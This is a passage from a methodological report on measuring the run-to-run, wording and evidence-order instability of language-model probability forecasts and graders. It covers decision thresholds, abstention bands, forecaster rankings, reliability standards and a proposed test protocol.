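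No new evidence arrived between the answers, so this doesn't show that the training would reduce the effect of intermediate ratings. Kim and colleagues aim for the martingale property, under which the expected future forecast equals the current one. This property alone doesn't make a model's answers sensible, because a model that picks one answer at random and repeats it forever has it too.

### When stability comes from ignoring evidence

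Any remedy that makes a model react less to everything will also make it look more stable. In the belief-adjustment model, for example, if two conflicting facts each move the belief by 20% of the available distance instead of 40%, the order gap falls from 16 points to 4. Each fact now has half the effect, but the order gap has shrunk by three quarters, so the model looks more stable even when the gap is measured relative to the size of its response.

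A good test of a remedy therefore needs changes that should move the forecast as well as changes that should not. Huang and colleagues built such a test from pairs of prompts that include a report by the same observer with the same result. In one prompt the report is a new measurement, and in the other it repeats an old one. For each pair, let c be the correct difference in log-odds between the two prompts and g the difference the model gives. The slope is then:

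slope = Σ c g / Σ c²

A slope of 1 is ideal, and 0 means the model treats new and repeated reports alike, whether it reacts to both or ignores both. With training on correct probabilities alone, the slope was 0.03 for Qwen3-4B and 0.07 for Phi-4-mini. The full method raised it to 0.78 and 0.77, while the models' errors in responding to new measurements stayed about the same. The models had learned to ignore repetition without ignoring evidence in general, though they still distinguished new reports from repeated ones less than they should.

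Ordinary forecasting questions have no known correct difference, but the experimenter can apply the same idea by comparing the model before and after the remedy. In the cancer trial example, the experimenter could change the rival drug's approval to a rejection and measure how far the forecast moves. Suppose that before the remedy, the forecast moves by 30 points and the order gap is 8 points. If the remedy halves the order gap and the forecast still moves by 29 points, the remedy has worked. If the forecast then moves by only 12 points, much of the new stability probably comes from a weaker response to evidence. Both measurements need several runs, because noise can hide a real change.

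A remedy that weakens a model's response to evidence can still improve its judgments. Every model in the biology probe overreacted to evidence on average, and Cao and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 overstated its factors more often than it understated them. In one of LEAP's tasks, the system had no usable evidence about which of four dates was correct and gave each 25%. That answer would be the same in every run, and it was better than the single-prompt answer, which assigned 63% to a wrong date. Only outcomes can show whether a remedy has made a model too cautious or corrected an overreaction, so the experimenter should also compare Brier scores on resolved questions before and after the remedy.

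## How stable a forecast must be before someone relies on it

No remedy removes all the instability, so anyone who uses a model's forecasts has to decide how much they can accept for their purpose. An error of four percentage points can reverse a decision about one drug trial, but it barely affects a ranking of forecasters over hundreds of questions.

### Advice with a decision threshold

Suppose an investor will back a trial if its chance of finishing is above 50%. Over many runs, the model's forecasts average 54%, with a standard deviation of 4 points, so the threshold is one standard deviation below the average. If the forecasts follow a bell curve, about 16% of runs fall below the threshold, and two runs lead to opposite decisions about 27% of the time (2 × 0.16 × 0.84).

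The table gives the same calculation for other distances between the average forecast and the threshold.

| Distance in standard deviations | Runs on the other side | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 43% |
| 1 | 16% | 27% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 12% |
| 2 | 2% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

If the investor averages four runs, the noise falls to 2 points and only about 2% of the averages fall below 50%. But reruns of one prompt don't capture the errors from wording and evidence order. With a total error of 6.8 points, as in the earlier worked example, 28% of single answers would fall below the threshold, and two answers would fall on opposite sides of it 40% of the time.

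To keep the share on the other side below 5%, the investor has to average at least this many runs:

n = (1.64 × σ / d)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of a single run, and d is the distance from the average forecast to the threshold. If σ is 4 points, a forecast needs 3 runs when d is 4 points and 44 runs when d is 1 point.

Those 44 runs may not be worth the trouble, because a mistake so close to the threshold costs little. Say the investor can pay 50 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the trial finishes. If 54% is the right probability, buying earns 4 cents on average, and the investor misses that gain when a run falls below 50% and leads them not to buy. This happens 16% of the time, for an average loss of 0.6 cents per contract. Reversals become more common but less costly as the forecast gets closer to the threshold. The average loss peaks at 0.17σ, or 0.7 cents, when the forecast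 is about 0.75σ from the threshold.

This assumes the average forecast is right. If the real probability were 45%, the 16% of runs below the threshold would lead to the better decision.

Some users have more to lose from a reversal than this calculation implies. A hospital might treat every patient whose estimated risk is above 50%. Two patients with identical records, each with an average estimate of 54%, would then get different treatment 27% of the time. The doctors might be nearly indifferent about whether to treat either patient alone and still find the inconsistency unacceptable. An institution that has to treat like cases alike therefore needs more stability than a trader does.

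Usually only a minority of cases are close enough to a threshold for instability to change the decision. Factories face a similar problem when they approve a part if an index of production quality, estimated from a limited sample, reaches a fixed value. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) examined 880 measured dimensions of parts. At least half had a decision reversal rate of zero, but about 8% had a rate above 20%, and the rates were highest near the approval value. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) found the same pattern in language models. It made small changes to French test questions, and in all six models tested, right answers most often turned wrong when the model's top two options had been closest in probability. A stability test that uses only clear-cut questions will therefore make a model look more stable than it is.

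Someone who follows a forecast over time has to compare two noisy numbers. If the noise in each has a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so a change since last month has to exceed about 11 points before noise alone is an unlikely explanation. Averaging five runs each month lowers that threshold to about 5 points.

### Graders and the band for withholding a verdict

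A grader that passes or fails answers can also withhold its verdict in close cases and send them to a person. How close a case must be to be sent on should depend on the grader's error and on what the user wants to rule out.

For the user to be 95% confident that the grader's long-run average is on the same side of the cutoff as its answer, the answer must be at least 1.64σ from the cutoff. The distance rises to about 2.3σ (1.64 × √2 × σ) for 95% confidence that a second run would give the same verdict, because the second run adds its own noise. Both figures assume that all long-run averages near the cutoff were equally likely beforehand.

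| Typical error of one answer | Band for the long-run average | Band for a second run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | ±3.3 points | ±4.7 points |
| 4 points | ±6.6 | ±9.3 |
| 6.8 points | ±11.2 | ±15.8 |

The wider band makes sense when a student can appeal and get a second grading.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) measured how often verdicts changed across repeated runs of Jev, a decision model that gives a probability that an answer meets a marking criterion. The researchers ran Jev five times on a set of answers called RiceChem and on a small subset of HealthBench, a medical benchmark. About 3% of the RiceChem verdicts changed at least once. On both sets, every verdict that changed had an average probability within ten points of 50%, so flagging every case in that range would have caught them all. The researchers found this range after seeing the results, so a grader should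 confirm it on new answers before relying on it.

Jev's overall accuracy barely changed across the five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.36 points on RiceChem under one way of asking. A teacher who looked only at accuracy would not learn that some students had passed in one run and failed in another. Luna, a language model that the researchers also used as a judge, was considerably less consistent than Jev, though the cases were not the same. In a spot check, it gave the same verdict twice on 71 of 82 cases.

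Other decision models are also consistent across repeated runs. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) ran the same 50 comparisons twice on each of five models. Four models made identical choices both times, and the fifth did so in 96% of cases. Fifty cases without a reversal are still compatible with a true reversal rate of up to about 6%. The paper concludes that one run is enough to estimate accuracy, but that results that depend on a probability threshold are slightly noisier.

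Withholding verdicts takes human time. If a grader's probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a band of ±9.3 points sends about 19% of the answers to a person. It is more efficient to grade everything once and then rerun only the answers inside the band. Averaging five runs shrinks the long-run band in the table from ±6.6 to ±2.9 points.

A band around the cutoff doesn't flag a wrong verdict that the grader gives with high confidence. It also fails for a model like DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which jumped between 0 and 100 on a fifth of the cancer trials. Each of those answers is far from the cutoff, so only reruns reveal the jumps.

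### Ranking forecasters

When someone compares forecasters over many questions, most of the random errors cancel, and the number of questions limits what the comparison can show. The online forecasting platform Metaculus provides a close comparison. In the summer of 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, as Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). If an event happens, the bots' score on that question is:

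score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A lead of 0.26 points means that the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability about 0.26% higher in relative terms, for example 50.13% instead of 50%.

If the teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 93.5% of the time. That p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with a real advantage of around six points for either team. Wilson's earlier report on the spring season, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), describes a similar result, in which the bots scored −1.25 over 99 questions, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Metaculus cautions against confusing such a result with a tie.

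The spring interval implies that the score on a single question had a standard deviation of about 18 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, that difference has to be at least:

detectable difference = 2.8 × 18 / √(number of questions)

| Questions | Smallest difference likely to show up |
|---|---|
| 99 | 5.1 points |
| 400 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 |
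| 2,500 | 1.0 |

Run-to-run noise adds little to this. For a forecast near 50%, noise of 4 points adds about 8 points of variation to the score. Variances add, so if the 18 points contained no run noise, the total would be √(18² + 8²) = 19.7 points. The evaluator would need about 20% more questions, or 4% more if the forecaster averages five runs. Even unlimited reruns on the same 99 questions could not bring the detectable difference below 5 points. An evaluator with a fixed budget should usually spend it on more questions rather than more reruns.

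Metaculus lets forecasters decide whether to run a model more than once. Its own bots generally search the web, answer the same prompt five times and submit one combined forecast. The tournament scores only that submission, so the spread of the five answers does not affect the ranking. Any noise left in the submission adds to the variation between questions, so the confidence interval already includes it.

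The choice of prompt is a bigger problem for comparing models. Metaculus ran 65 of its own bots in the spring with the same prompt but different models or research methods. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at high effort had the highest average score, 11.3 points, followed by Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet with 8.9. The intervals around those scores overlap, and Metaculus acknowledges that the prompt may have suited some models better than others. More runs or more questions would not remove that error. To rank models rather than combinations of a model and a prompt, an evaluator has to use several prompts.

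### What existing guidance asks for

No forecasting platform or official body appears to have set a limit on how much a model's probability may vary between equivalent requests. Metaculus sets conditions for its bot tournaments, such as requiring prize winners to complete a survey, but none of them limits this variation. Researchers who want a standard have to borrow one from elsewhere.

The most familiar cutoff is a reliability coefficient of 0.70, which Choi and colleagues also use for model judges. People usually trace it to the 1978 edition of *Psychometric Theory*, where the psychologist Jum Nunnally considered 0.70 sufficient for the early stages of research. For important decisions about individual people, Nunnally wanted at least 0.90 and preferably 0.95. The 0.70 cutoff therefore doesn't justify relying on a single forecast.

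Even a coefficient of 0.90 doesn't guarantee stable decisions. The forecaster in the worked example has that coefficient on varied questions, but 28% of its answers would still cross a threshold four points from its average.

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published jointly by three American professional associations, are closer to what a forecaster needs. They set no universal minimum for reliability. For a test with a cutoff, they call for the standard error near the cutoff and an estimate of how many people would get the same classification if they took the test again. For the investor whose average forecast is 54%, the equivalent figure is a 73% chance that a repeated forecast would fall on the same side of the cutoff.

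*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* ties its testing requirements to the type of claim. Researchers who study a model's own behaviour, or use it to simulate people, must always test whether reruns and rewordings change the results. Those who use it as a tool must do so only if they plan to use it repeatedly or at scale. This exemption makes sense for the workflow's example, a one-off set of experimental materials, because researchers can inspect them before use. It makes less sense for a one-off forecast, because inspecting a forecast of 67% doesn't show whether the next run would give 55%.

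The workflow suggests between 5 and 100 runs, or running the model until the average is precise enough. Its example is a 95% interval of ±0.2 on a five-point scale, equivalent to ±5 percentage points on a probability scale. If forecasts have a standard deviation of 4 points across runs, that takes about five runs, while an interval of ±2 points takes about 18. This rule covers only reruns of the same prompt. For instruments that researchers will reuse, the workflow also recommends testing new versions of the model.

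Other guidance concerns disclosure. *Randomness in large language models* (Vilhuber, 2026) proposes a reporting standard for research that uses model outputs as data, treating each output as a draw from a distribution rather than a fixed measurement. Readers can then judge how noisy the outputs are, but they still have to decide how much noise is acceptable.

Economists often measure how well a model forecasts by having it "predict" past events while telling it to ignore everything after a certain date. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) uses a stability test to check whether the model follows that instruction. One of its prompts sets the date at May 2005, gives the current US interest rate, growth and inflation, and tells the model not to use any other knowledge from after May 2002. The model then forecasts the interest rate for May 2006.

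The first test keeps the figures and the 2002 limit but moves the forecast date far beyond the model's release. If the model ignores later events as instructed, its forecasts should have the same distribution for both dates. A difference suggests that the model is using what it knows about 2006. The second test also moves the limit up to the date of the original forecast, to detect whether the model benefits from background knowledge of the period, which it will not have when forecasting future events.

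None of the models Eliseev and Seleznev tested passed either test, and they note that passing wouldn't prove a model unbiased. A sceptic could reply that a date is information, since an economist might reasonably forecast differently for 2005 and for a distant future year with the same figures. Still, a failure is a good reason to doubt an impressive record on past events, and a Brier score alone would not provide that reason.

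### Whether a good track record is enough

Someone could argue that a forecaster with good scores on many resolved questions needs no separate stability test. The Brier score already penalizes noise, and a trader who makes hundreds of small bets needs forecasts that are good on average.

AI models' forecasting track record is also getting strong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compares models with people who have exceptional forecasting records. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* reports that models' calibration holds up under different prompts and elicitation methods, and calls this ability "largely mature" for most models.

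However, two prompts can be equally well calibrated overall and still give different probabilities for the same event. Brier scores are also too coarse to reveal much instability. On the 1,367 events in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, GPT-5 scored 0.184, with a 95% margin of error of ±0.006. Run-to-run noise with a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points would add 0.006 to a score, which is no larger than that margin, even though answers to identical requests would differ by about nine points on average.

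That much noise matters to someone who acts on a single answer. A patient who gets wrong advice isn't helped by the model's good average performance across other patients.

A model's track record may also not apply to the question being asked. Alexander lists conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, among the kinds of question where the models' ability is still uncertain. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that language models have not matched superforecasters in the company's client work. This is weak evidence, because Good Judgment sells human forecasts and concedes that its sample is small. The report also cites a large lead for Metaculus's professionals, but the spring and summer 2026 results have made that comparison out of date. It is still reasonable to worry that a track record won't carry over, and stability tests help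 because, like the consistency checks, they don't require knowing the outcome. If equivalent requests about an event in 2035 give answers from 20% to 70%, a single run isn't reliable, however well the model has scored in the past.

A forecast can be accurate and stable without being useful when the model has access to a market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined ForecastBench's market questions, where forecasters receive the current price. By August 2026, none of the 527 forecasters had beaten that price once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. A program that copied the price would have done as well as the market and given the same answer under every wording and evidence order, but the user would have learned nothing new.

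Defenders of the models can also point out that human experts are inconsistent, so it would be odd to reject a model for a smaller error than that of the expert it would replace. Evidence order shifted the physicians' estimates of infection by eight points, and in the criminal cases it affected people's ratings of guilt more than GPT-5.2's.

This is a good argument against demanding perfect stability, but testing is still necessary. Two physicians tend to make partly different errors, so a second opinion can correct the first. Asking the same model again with the same layout repeats any consistent order effect, and the effect also recurs for every other user who uses that layout. The human benchmark in forecasting contests is also steadier than a single expert, because Metaculus combines forecasts from ten professionals. Rerunning a model costs far less than repeating a human judgment.

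Accuracy matters most however a forecast is used. A good record on similar questions is probably enough for a large set of small bets, but a user making a single consequential decision also needs to know whether an equivalent request would have led to different advice.

### A short test protocol

The protocol below is this report's synthesis, and no platform or standards body has adopted it. It assumes that the forecaster reads a fixed set of evidence. A system that searches the web also needs a test in which it repeats the search.

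1. **Set the requirement first.** Write down the decision threshold and the share of reversals the user can accept. Choose about 50 questions like the ones the forecaster will face, including some near the threshold. Save the evidence with its dates, and record the model version and settings.
2. **Rerun.** Send each original prompt five times in separate conversations, with any stored answers switched off.
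3. **Reorder.** Put the evidence in four other orders, including the reverse of the original, and run each twice. Keep the dates on the items.
4. **Reword.** Write five other versions of the question that add no information, and run each twice. Have a person check that they mean the same thing.
5. **Change the evidence.** Reverse one important fact in each question and run the new prompt five times. The forecast should move clearly in the right direction.
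6. **Report the error from each facet.** Give the errors from runs, order and wording separately, with any consistent shift and the share of very large jumps. Add the share of questions on which two equivalent requests lead to different decisions.
7. **Check accuracy.** Score the forecaster on resolved questions that the model could not have seen in training, and compare it with a constant forecast at the base rate.
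8. **Retest after every model update.** Repeat step 2 on the same questions and saved evidence, and repeat the other steps if the forecasts have changed. Run step 2 on a schedule too, in case the provider replaces the model without notice.

Steps 2 to 5 take 28 requests per question, or 1,400 for 50 questions. If the noise is about 4 points on every question, running all 50 five times before an update and five times after it will usually reveal a uniform shift of one point. On a single question, the average of five runs must move by about 5 points before the update is a more likely explanation than noise.
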